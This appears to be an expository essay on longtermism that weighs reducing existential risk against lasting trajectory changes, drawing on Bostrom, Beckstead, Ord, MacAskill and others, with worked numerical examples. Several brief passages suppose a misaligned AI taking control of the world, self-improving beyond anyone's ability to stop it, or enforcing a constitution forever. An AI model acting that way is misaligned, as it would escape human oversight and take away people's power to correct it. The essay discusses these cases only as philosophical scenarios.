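# Does the far future depend by degrees on present values, or mainly on whether we survive?

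## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present decisions on the distant future matter a great deal, and in its strong form that they matter most. The usual reason is the number of people still to live, for which Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10^16 as a typical lower-end estimate. Those who accept longtermism disagree about how present actions could affect the distant future. In one possible future, a war or an engineered disease ends civilisation this century and nothing replaces it. In another, civilisation carries on for a million years under a constitution that nobody ever manages to amend, and each of those ten thousand centuries is one per cent worse than it would otherwise have been.

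The catastrophe would be much worse than the constitution, but both losses are large. If each century would otherwise have been worth one unit, the loss is ten thousand units from the catastrophe and a hundred from the constitution. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By that measure, the constitution, if it is certain, is exactly as bad as a one per cent chance of the catastrophe. People dispute whether the constitution belongs in this calculation at all. They disagree about whether a future is likely to turn out "one per cent worse", whether any constitution could keep mattering for a million years, and whether anybody today could tell that this one would do harm.

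In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. The catastrophe shortens the duration, and the constitution lowers the average. He complains that the term "existential risk" blurs together these two ways of losing value.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

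Extinction is the end of the human species. As a measure of what is at stake in the long term it fits badly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the thing to fear is an early end. She adds that if Homo sapiens evolved into another species, or gave way to some other kind of being with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, an impartial observer need not count that as a disaster. The end of the human species and the end of all civilisation descended from humans are therefore separate events. An AI system that killed everyone and went on to build a growing civilisation of machines, a possibility MacAskill raises in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), would end the species and leave a civilisation standing. (Forethought is a research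 organisation that has published several of the papers in this debate.)

Existential catastrophe is a wider notion than extinction. The standard definition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for a good future. A world government that could never be overthrown, and under which nearly everyone lived badly, would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Assadi, gives the example of a future in which a misaligned AI took control and kept some humans alive, much as humans have kept giant pandas.

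The word "drastic" makes the definition vague. Greaves uses the loss of a "large fraction" of the value of humanity's future, and she allows that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable readings. So a permanent tyranny that destroyed 60% of that value would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

An existential catastrophe can also be defined by a loss of either realised value or expected value. Suppose a dictatorship seizes the whole world, looks permanent, and collapses after ten years. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if we use expected value, even though the world then got lucky, but not if we use realised value. Greaves inclines towards expected value, but is careful about what counts as changing it. In a case she calls Secret lock-in, a regime has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner core knows this, and the resistance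 goes on hoping. If the public found out, its estimate of the future's value would collapse that day, but the catastrophe would still date from the takeover rather than the discovery.

### Trajectory, path dependence and lock-in

A trajectory is the path of civilisation over time. Writers often draw it as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value being realised at each moment up the side, so that the area under the curve is the total. The end of civilisation drops the curve to zero, while the constitution presses it down slightly along its whole length. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, by some route other than making existential catastrophe more or less likely. (Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation did much to start the discussion, counted catastrophe as one kind of trajectory change. The narrower usage makes it possible to set the two side by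 side.)

People can change a trajectory only if the future is path-dependent, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. If every advanced civilisation ended up with the same institutions regardless of what its founders wrote in its constitution, the constitution would stop mattering after a few centuries.

Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. Forethought adopts the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can.) Under this definition, a feature of society locks in at a particular time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping more than a trivial probability.

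Society can keep changing after lock-in in this sense. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete for dominance after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but the result of the contest could still have narrowed the range of likely futures. Lock-in can also occur when a ruling group is free to change course at any time but never wants to. Because "notable" and "significantly" are vague, there is no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence. Forethought's 2026 paper uses "lock-in" more strictly, to mean entering, or being drawn towards, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Its main example of how that might happen is an AI system whose task is to enforce a constitution forever.

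### Gradation, persistence and foresight

The doubts about the constitution were doubts about three different things, and people often argue about one of them as though it settled another.

Gradation concerns how the values of possible futures are spread. The ways the next million years could go might cover the whole range of value, with many futures 30%, 60% or 95% as good as the best feasible one. Or they might cluster at two levels, one near zero and one very high, with few in between. Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for the claim that futures cluster this way whatever we do.

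Persistence is how long an effect lasts. Forethought asks for effects that, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation. A reform that improved life for three hundred years would be a great success by ordinary standards, but it would cover only 0.03% of a million years.

Foresight concerns whether anyone can tell in advance which way an effect will go. An example from Greaves shows that an effect can persist without being foreseeable. Helping a stranger across the road slightly alters who meets whom, and so which people are later born, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century later. That effect would last as long as any effect could, but it would give nobody a reason not to help the stranger, because walking past might equally well lead to the tyranny.

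The answers can combine in almost any way. Outcomes might range smoothly from terrible to superb, while every deliberate push towards the better ones fades within a few generations. Or they might cluster at two extremes, with present-day values permanently and quite predictably determining how likely each extreme is. We therefore can't infer how outcomes are spread from the fact that many historical effects have faded, or infer that anyone can steer away from a mediocre future from the fact that one is possible.

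Greaves and Tarsney's doubts about trying to permanently improve the world's values or institutions fall under two of these headings and do not concern gradation. They see no clear mechanism that would make such improvements last, whereas extinction plainly has one. They also think any estimate of the benefits rests on highly subjective probabilities, given that people have been pushing values and institutions in hundreds of competing directions for thousands of years.

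### What it is that varies by degrees

Even if outcomes cluster at two extremes, a small change in present values can change the expected value of the future by a small amount, because it can slightly shift the probability of each extreme. In a raffle with one prize and a thousand tickets, for example, a player either wins or loses, but each extra ticket adds a thousandth of the prize to the player's expected winnings.

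The far future could work like the raffle. According to what Greaves and Tarsney call the Many Levers argument, many present-day variables, such as the rate of economic growth, average education, norms of tolerance and civility, or the relative power of particular states, probably make some small difference to the expected value of the far future. For instance, the reasons to think faster growth is good in the long run probably don't exactly balance the reasons to think it is bad. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive as a guide to everyday choices, since nobody knows how weak these effects are. Because the argument is about expected value, even a person who believed that every possible future is either splendid or worthless could accept it. They would take it to mean that a little more tolerance today makes a splendid future a little more likely.

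The claim that the future depends continuously on present values can be about expected value or about the outcomes themselves. The claim about expected value is weak, and people on most sides could accept it. The dispute is over the much stronger claim that futures of every intermediate quality are realistically possible and that present values help determine which one occurs.

### Splitting an action's value in two

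MacAskill and Assadi offer a formula that keeps the two routes of influence apart. Let x be some action and b a baseline, which they take to be wasting the time or money in question. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe given x, and K_x is the expected value of the future given x and given that no such catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The change in expected value from doing x is then:

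ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

If we set the value of a future after existential catastrophe at zero, the expected value of x is P_x K_x and that of the baseline is P_b K_b. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b splits the difference between them into two parts. The first, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the baseline value of a future without catastrophe. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its trajectory impact, which is the change in the value of a future without catastrophe multiplied by the chance of such a future under the action.

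Assigning every catastrophic future a value of zero is a simplification, and a poor one if "drastic" means a loss of only half. The threshold for "drastic" also determines which part of the formula covers a given harm.

Their main example is a case called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0. But the new government reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

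If bioterrorism is the only existential risk and K_b is set at 1, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. Forming the world government therefore has a total impact of −0.04, a loss of about 4% of the future's expected value. The total would still be negative if there were other dangers that the government didn't affect. For example, if civilisation had only an even chance of surviving those, both impacts would halve. The government would break even only if the risk it removed were 5%.

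The 5% loss is stipulated, so the case is not evidence about what an actual world government would do. It shows that the goals of lowering existential risk and raising expected value can conflict. Its conclusion also depends on all three matters above, as one can see by changing the assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the authoritarian controls lapse after the first tenth of the future, and that value is spread evenly over time. The trajectory impact shrinks to −0.005, so the government is worth having, with a net gain of 0.005. Or suppose the effect would be permanent but could be good or bad, with a 60% chance that the government makes the future 5% worse and a 40% chance that it makes it 5% better. The expected loss is then 1%, which cancels the gain in safety.

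Changing the assumption about gradation leaves the total impact the same but changes how well a simpler rule performs. Suppose the future can't be just 5% worse, because authoritarian world governments either develop into something excellent or destroy nearly everything of value, and this one has a 5% chance of causing that destruction. Now P_x is 0.95 and K_x is still 1. The trajectory impact is zero and the existential impact is −0.04, which gives the same total as in the original case. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone following it would form the government in the original case, at a loss of 0.04, but would rightly refuse to form it in this one.

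Three views of the long term differ on these points. On the first, which Bostrom has suggested, likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, so almost all impact is existential. On the second, the future's value varies by degrees with the values, institutions and distribution of power that present generations hand on, so trajectory impact can rival or outweigh existential impact. On the third, persistence scepticism, the effects of anything short of the end of civilisation eventually disappear, so K_x and K_b are practically equal for any action anyone could take.

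## The view that futures are either very good or nearly worthless

This view grew out of an argument about how fast technology should advance. Until humanity spreads into space, nearly all of the universe's resources go to waste, which gives people who care about the very long term a reason to want faster progress. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay and concluded that it is enormous but matters very little compared with the risk of never spreading into space.

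### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Bostrom begins by estimating how many people the reachable universe could support, counting only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains roughly 10^13 stars. Each star might power a planet-sized computer performing 10^42 operations a second. Engineers have outlined such a computer, but nobody can yet build one. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay in colonizing the supercluster would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for every second of delay.

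Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his more conservative figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

Making sure that we eventually colonise space matters more than doing it sooner, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Delay loses only a small part of the future, at its beginning, while failure to colonise loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically change the date of colonisation by years or decades. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

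Suppose the resources stay usable for a billion years and yield the same value in each. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point is then worth about 1% of the total, or ten million years of that value. Bringing colonisation forward by a decade is worth roughly as much as lowering the chance of failure by one in a hundred million. The huge population figures don't affect this comparison, because they multiply both sides equally. They matter only when we compare either goal with ordinary philanthropy.

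Bostrom therefore tells standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He thinks many other people should agree, including those who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they don't count a person's good for less because many other people exist or because it comes later. Some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, though.

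The argument has less force for people who care only about the wellbeing of those who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about forty years from each of six billion lives. On this view, that is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't outweigh everything else. If people alive today have even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy the colonisation of space, extinction becomes much worse on this view. But there is also a reason to hurry colonisation, since people alive today might die of old age before it happens.

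All of this compares reaching the stars with reaching them late or never, but not with reaching them in a worse condition. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilisation able to colonise a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. That assumption is enough to settle whether speed or safety matters more. But if survival is already likely, making every future life 1% better would be worth about as much as removing a percentage point of risk, and the ten-million-year figure gives no reason to prefer either.

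### Maxipok and the reply to Beckstead

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned his conclusion into Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb at best, and meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole.

Many outcomes are OK in this sense. If only the loss of more than half of humanity's potential is "drastic", then a civilisation that achieves 60% of its potential and one that achieves 99% are both OK, and Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the second. Beckstead raised this kind of objection in a 2013 essay, arguing that Bostrom had shown that existential risk matters more than the speed of development, but not that it matters more than other lasting changes to civilisation's trajectory. He published Bostrom's emailed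 reply with the essay.

Bostrom accepted that a broader principle is more likely to be correct. But people who keep broadening principles for that reason end up with "do what is best", which no one can object to but which gives no guidance. Whether a narrower rule is useful depends on what the world is like. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if the futures we should expect "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. It is less useful if there are many roughly equally plausible scenarios that vary continuously in quality, in which case people need a more complicated calculation.

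He gave two reasons for expecting the sharp division. He said that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would move closer to the best possible track over time.

The second reason would close the gap in the 2003 argument by turning differences in quality into something like delays. A civilisation might start at 60% of the best achievable level and reach the best level after a million years. Even if it made no progress until the very end, it would lose the equivalent of 400,000 good years, or 0.04% of a billion. On this scale, a flaw that looks serious to the people living with it would matter about as little as a delay. But Bostrom called this only "a thought" and didn't defend it in the email.

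He also conceded that in certain scenarios, global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome with them. He thought people who disagreed about ethics could agree on the aim of creating a civilisation that could be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and find acceptable compromises where not. A LessWrong post, *Beyond Maxipok*, proposes something similar as a complement to the rule. It argues that avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term outcome, and that a great future would almost certainly result partly from a good process of reflection.

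Bostrom's view can support extensive work on values and institutions. He told Beckstead that Maxipok is neutral between direct methods of reducing risk, such as asteroid defence, and indirect ones. A follower of Maxipok could spend a whole career improving governments, but would judge the work by how much it raised the chance of an OK outcome.

### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

In the online discussion of Beckstead's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, worried that the debate had become too abstract. He thought the case for Maxipok rests partly on the features of actual dangers, many of which have thresholds. One of his examples was the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that killing the last thousand people would be much worse than killing everyone else.

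His other examples involved AI. An AI with the wrong goals might improve itself so quickly that nobody could stop it. An AI designed to work out what is good, instead of following a fixed list of values, might only need to be good enough at it. The idea seems to be that such an AI would correct its makers' remaining mistakes, while one that fell short would prevent anyone from correcting them. The makers' errors would then eliminate either very little of the future's value or almost all of it.

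Yudkowsky therefore pictured the future as "just a pass-fail test", which humanity passes if it builds a stable, self-improving AI of this kind before something permanently prevents anyone from doing so. He thought the most likely obstacle was a self-improving AI without the right goals, though a war fought with nanotechnology could also prevent it. On this view, someone who thought that safe AI was easy to build, or that its builders were sure to be competent, should concentrate on preventing such a war, but Yudkowsky thought humanity was far behind on the AI problem.

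The test is pass-or-fail only if one AI system, or several with the same aims, decides how the future goes. Beckstead agreed that thresholds were important, but thought more decentralised futures, run by markets or democracies, were also plausible. In those futures, more gradual changes might matter a great deal.

Another participant argued that any flaw in the future would be either temporary or an existential catastrophe, which leaves no separate category for trajectory change. The participant reasoned that our descendants will be much more capable than we are and will repair any flaw they can. A flaw they can't repair, such as a tyrannical constitution enforced by unbeatable technology, is already an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Beckstead answered that a permanent flaw is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic. A constitution that nobody could amend,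 and that made every century 1% worse, would be a permanent flaw without a drastic loss.

### Dichotomy stated precisely

MacAskill and Assadi later turned Bostrom's remark about two categories into an exact claim, Dichotomy. Forethought defines it in terms of the difference that intelligent life originating from humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, whatever anyone does, this difference has a significant probability of being close to zero, a significant probability of being very high, and little probability of being anything in between.

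The part about actions is essential because somebody might be able to create an intermediate future even if every future that now looks likely is at one extreme or the other. For example, they might found a world government that made everything 5% worse forever.

The paper also gives a more precise version of Maxipok. On this version, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best in its overall impact must be close to near-best in its existential impact. For instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Strong World Government is a counterexample because the better choice, refusing to form the government, has no existential impact.

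Dichotomy doesn't imply this version of Maxipok by itself. We need two further assumptions:

- People can meaningfully change the total probability of the outcomes in the catastrophe cluster.
- Moving an outcome around within a cluster makes very little difference to its value compared with moving it from one cluster to the other.

Forethought regards these assumptions as fairly innocuous and doesn't dispute them, but they depend on each other. Suppose the bad cluster sits at 0 and the good cluster runs from 0.99 to 1. Moving the future from the bottom of the good cluster to the top gains at most 0.01, about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the best available policy cuts the risk by ten points, trajectory impact will hardly affect which policy is best. But if nobody can cut the risk by more than a tenth of a point, and somebody can reliably move the future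 across the good cluster, that move is worth about ten times as much as the cut in risk. The good cluster therefore has to be narrow compared with the change in risk that people can achieve.

Forethought considers three reasons for believing Dichotomy. The first is convergence, the idea that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90% of it. The second is that value may have an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. The third is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than almost all other likely uses that a future without them is nearly worthless by comparison.

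These reasons imply different things about how much survival is worth. If civilisations converge, or the limit on value is low, almost any decent civilisation that survives will do very well. But if the best uses of resources are vastly superior, a peaceful and happy civilisation could last a billion years and still belong in the near-worthless cluster, because it never put its resources to those uses. Someone who accepted Dichotomy for that reason would have to care a lot about what the survivors valued.

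### A weaker version

In a forum comment on the 2026 paper, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt called strict Dichotomy relatively implausible (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He guessed that Bostrom wouldn't have accepted it either when he wrote about Maxipok, and suggested a weaker claim.

The weaker claim is about things that could become locked in, would predictably affect the total value of civilisation over the long term, and would move us away from the best outcomes. Cotton-Barratt claims that most of these would leave us with a future less than 10% as good as the futures without any such lock-in. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves.

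The word "most" in the weaker claim allows for exceptions. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the universe might be split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. Such a future would have about half the possible value, which strict Dichotomy rules out.

If the weaker claim is true, it largely answers Beckstead. The constitution that makes everything 1% worse for ever is still possible, but unusual. The typical bad constitution that nobody could amend would destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent it.

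A rule of thumb can work well despite a few exceptions. Imagine ten possible lock-ins, all equally unlikely and equally easy to prevent. Nine would leave 5% of the future's value, and the tenth would leave 50%. Someone who worried only about the first nine would ignore less than 6% of the expected loss. They would do nearly as well as someone who worked out the value of every outcome, with much less effort.

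However, the example depends on the ten lock-ins being equally likely. If the mild one were twenty times as likely as each of the others, it would account for more than half of the expected loss, even though the other nine would still be catastrophes. The mild one might also be much easier to prevent. Cotton-Barratt's claim is about what most lock-ins would do, so we can't tell from it where effort would achieve the most. The claim also doesn't cover lasting influences that fall short of lock-in.

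It is also not obvious why a typical bad lock-in would remove as much as nine tenths of the future's value. One possible explanation is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, so nearly any permanent mistake about values would miss them. Another is that civilisations that remain free to change tend to converge on something excellent, and a lock-in stops them from doing so. Either explanation would rely on one of the disputed claims used to support strict Dichotomy. Cotton-Barratt gives neither, and says only that he has more intuitive sympathy for the weaker claim.

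## The view that the future varies by degrees

Cotton-Barratt allows for modest permanent flaws in the future but expects them to be unusual. Beckstead, by contrast, argued in 2013 that small lasting improvements might do as much for the far future as preventing catastrophe, and that Bostrom's case for Maxipok gives no reason to think otherwise.

### What the size of the future supports

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013), like Bostrom, began with how long the future could be. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. On those figures, the expected length of the future is at least ten billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Extraordinary success with present problems might make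 this century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century. If future centuries are about as good as ours, the reduction in risk is worth a hundred times as much.

The result comes from multiplying a very long future by a small fraction, and the same calculation applies to changes that don't affect the risk of extinction. A change that made the whole future one millionth better would also be worth 10,000 years at the present standard. Beckstead thought that a lasting shift in people's values or social norms could improve or worsen the future by a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth. He concluded that the size of the future is a reason to pursue lasting improvements in general, not just to prevent extinction.

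In the essay that drew Bostrom's emailed reply, Beckstead traced the problem to one step in the argument for Maxipok. The argument assumes that humanity's long-term potential matters most and that people can reduce existential risk by a worthwhile amount. These premises justify concentrating on existential risk only if nothing else people could do would help that potential more, and Bostrom had not shown that.

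Extinction would be far worse than a slight decline in social norms. But Beckstead argued that a problem's size is only a weak reason to work on it, because so much depends on how hard it is to solve and how many people are already trying. If a million dollars could either cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million or improve norms enough to make the future one millionth better, spending it on norms would do ten times as much good.

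Those prices are invented, and Beckstead had no real ones. He still thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future. It works even if we know very little about what that future will be like, and markets and governments have little incentive to do it.

In a later post, Beckstead gave a version of the argument for people who see nothing wrong with future people never existing. He borrowed a case from Parfit in which a community decides to use up its resources, making living standards slightly higher for two centuries and much lower for many centuries after. The decision affects who has children and when, so the people born in the poor centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the decision seems to have harmed none of them, but most people still think it was bad.

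Beckstead inferred that the quality of future lives matters even when our choices determine who will exist. He added a Principle of Scale, under which improving the lives of N people is N times as good as improving one. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to care enormously about how well the future goes if people survive, even if they don't care whether a large future population exists. Some philosophers reject the Principle of Scale because they think a benefit to one person matters less when many others exist.

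### Proximate benefits, faster development and trajectory changes

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child can now see, which Beckstead calls a proximate benefit, meaning a fairly immediate and predictable one. The cure may also speed up development. The child grows up to be more productive, the parents have more time for other things, and the country's economy grows very slightly faster, so some inventions arrive a little sooner. A trajectory change goes further and alters where civilisation is heading.

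Beckstead judges his historical examples by what would have happened otherwise. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, somebody else would have invented it later, so Edison mostly sped up development. The particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else, and the document is hard to amend, so Beckstead counts it as a trajectory change.

Faster development may also affect the far future indirectly, by changing existential risk. Beckstead gives a deliberately rough calculation. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity got through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth. The risk of extinction would then fall by 10^-8,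 which adds 100 expected years if the future is expected to last ten billion years. Beckstead was open to a rival calculation in which faster development subtracts 100 expected years, but he thought it unlikely that all such effects would cancel out.

He distinguished between targeted ways of shaping the far future, such as deflecting an asteroid, and broad ones, such as improving education. People can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each of them, but small trajectory changes are too numerous to list, and few are recognisable in advance. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The framers of the US Constitution could tell that their decisions might matter for a long time, but they would still have struggled to predict which clauses would do the most good.

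Beckstead advised that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions about it. He therefore favoured improving education, parenting, science and politics, and spreading humanitarian values, in the hope of producing many small improvements that nobody could foresee individually. But he expected efforts to prevent suffering on factory farms to have few lasting effects, so he came to consider them less important relative to other work than he had before.

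The case for broad work is weaker than the case against relying only on targeted work. If nobody can foresee the effects of better education, advocates of broad work still have to explain why those effects should be good on balance. Beckstead called the link between ordinary good works and trajectory changes "very subtle and speculative". He thought targeted work had a different weakness, since it often depends on long plans with many uncertain steps, and he left the choice between the two open.

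### Three flaws that might last

The critic who thought that every flaw would be either temporary or an existential catastrophe asked for a counterexample. Beckstead offered three tentative ones.

- **Early shares of resources.** A civilisation that is starting to expand might divide the available resources according to people's wealth at the time. If those who would use them well happen to be poor, less will ever go to good purposes.
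- **Constitutions that are hard to amend.** A legal system might favour some classes of people and allow changes only with the support of a large supermajority, which reformers never obtain.
- **Inferior standards.** People might settle on hardware, software or units of measurement that are worse than the alternatives but too costly to replace, much as the United States has kept its customary units instead of going metric.

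The case of inferior standards is the weakest. Replacing a standard causes a one-off loss, while the benefits of a better one last as long as civilisation does. People who weighed these patiently, and could act together, would keep the bad standard only if it caused a smaller total loss over the whole future than switching would. The most they could lose is therefore the loss from one changeover. Beckstead himself thought that each such flaw would reduce the future's value by only an extremely small fraction, though there might be many.

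The constitution could do much more damage, but only if the people who benefit from it can block reform for a very long time. Suppose it makes life 10% worse and reformers have a 1% chance of success in each century. It would then last about 10,000 years on average, which is 1% of a million-year future, so the expected loss is about 0.1% of the future's total value. A much larger loss would require something that kept the chance of reform close to zero, such as AI systems that enforced the constitution.

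Beckstead later apologised for not acknowledging what was right in the criticism, which included the point that few of ancient societies' arrangements matter now. He agreed that people with good values would find and fix most flaws, and that the details of most standards would probably stop mattering. He also said he had no quantitative arguments for small trajectory changes and saw no clear way to develop them.

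### Ord's framework

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, later developed mathematics for comparing lasting changes. He writes v(t) for the value of humanity at time t, measured in units of value per year. The present is time 0, and humanity's future ends at time τ. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve between those times:

V = ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to τ = v̄τ

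Here v̄ is the average of v(t) over the whole future. The framework doesn't require a particular account of what is valuable, but the account must let us assign value to particular times and add it up. That rules out, for example, judging a history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Ord gives value in the distant future the same weight as value now.

He then considers four idealized ways to change the curve. An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed time, δt. A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a factor γ_t, so a 1% speed-up achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises value by a fixed amount, δv, at every time, and an enhancement multiplies it by a factor γ_v.

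The value of an advancement or a speed-up also depends on what would end humanity's future. Faster progress doesn't change the date of an end that comes from outside, like the death of a star, but it does bring forward an end that comes from humanity's own development, like a dangerous invention.

To compare the formulas using numbers, suppose the future lasts a million years and value rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year to 19. The average is then 10 units a year, and V is ten million.

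| Change | New trajectory | Effect on V | Scales with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end | v(t + δt) | (v_τ − v_0)δt | Final value minus present value | One year: +18 |
| Advancement, end comes forward | v(t + δt) | −v_0δt | Present value | One year: −1 |
| Speed-up, fixed end | v(γ_t t) | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ_t)τ | Duration, and final value minus average value | 1%: about +89,000 |
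| Speed-up, end comes forward | v(γ_t t) | −v̄(1 − 1/γ_t)τ | Duration and average value | 1%: about −99,000 |
| Gain | v(t) + δv | τδv | Duration | 0.1 units a year: +100,000 |
| Enhancement | γ_v v(t) | (γ_v − 1)v̄τ | Duration and average value | 1%: +100,000 |

The formulas for advancements, and for speed-ups with a fixed end, are approximations for small changes. An advancement of one year skips a year at today's level of value. If the end is fixed, the advancement also adds a year at the final level, so the benefit is the value of the added year minus the value of the skipped one. If the end also comes a year earlier, no added year makes up for the skipped one.

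The duration of the future doesn't appear in either formula for an advancement. If the future in the example lasted ten times as long and rose to the same height, a year's advancement would still be worth 18 units, while the gain and the enhancement would each be worth a million. If instead the whole curve were ten times as high, the enhancement would be worth a million but the gain would still be worth 100,000. People who expect the future to be both very long and much better than the present therefore have the most reason to look for enhancements. The opposite of an enhancement is a diminution, such as a constitution that makes every century 1% worse (γ_v = 0.99).

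### Comparing enhancements with existential risk

If humanity is otherwise certain to survive, a permanent 1% enhancement of a future worth V is worth 0.01V, exactly as much as removing a one-percentage-point chance of losing that future. If survival is uncertain, the enhancement is worth less, because there may be nobody to benefit from it. In an example of Ord's, the near-term risk of existential catastrophe is 20%, and some action raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. This multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, so an enhancement would have to be 1.25% to match it. If the risk were 50%, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as a 2% enhancement.

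Advancements do much worse in this comparison, as Bostrom had already argued about delays in colonising space. Ord adds that they are hard to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. In a million-year future, a one-year advancement would be worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of near-term survival.

Enhancements are also hard to find because an improvement doesn't count as permanent if people would have made it later anyway. Ord regards this as a serious challenge to many proposed enhancements. It applies much less to existential catastrophes, because they are by definition irreversible or nearly so. He thinks the enhancements best able to meet the challenge involve something becoming locked in. For example, if civilisation's guiding values will become fixed at some date, improving them before then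 could affect everything afterwards.

MacAskill thought that Ord had given enhancements too little attention. In the online discussion of the chapter, he pointed out that future people might never make an improvement because they don't want it. He imagined one society run by people who want to maximise happiness and another run by people who want to satisfy preferences. Even if the first society would produce more value, the second would have no motive to change. Ord replied that he might count permanent rule by people with the wrong moral theory as an existential catastrophe. A clear case of an enhancement would need a smaller loss, or values that were only partly locked in.

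That reply narrows what can count as an enhancement, which has to depend on something that is fixed firmly enough to last but does not destroy most of the future's value. We can't use Ord's formulas to work out whether there are many such things, because the formulas take the size and permanence of an effect as inputs. In the same discussion, Ord said that of the changes he had considered, reducing existential risk excited him most, followed by enhancements.

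### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed judging an event's long-term importance by the significance, persistence and contingency of the state of affairs it brings about. Significance is the average value that the state of affairs adds while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the event. Multiplying the three gives the long-term value of bringing that state of affairs about.

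Suppose reformers write a charter of rights that makes the world two units a year better for a thousand years. If nobody would otherwise have written one, the charter adds 2,000 units. If others would have written an equally good one a century later, the reformers' charter makes a difference for only 100 of the 1,000 years, so its contingency is 0.1 and it adds 200 units. Ord's permanent gain is the special case in which the improvement lasts until the end of humanity's future and would never have come about otherwise.

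The invention of farming rates high on significance and persistence but low on contingency, since, as Ord notes, it happened independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers probably brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up.

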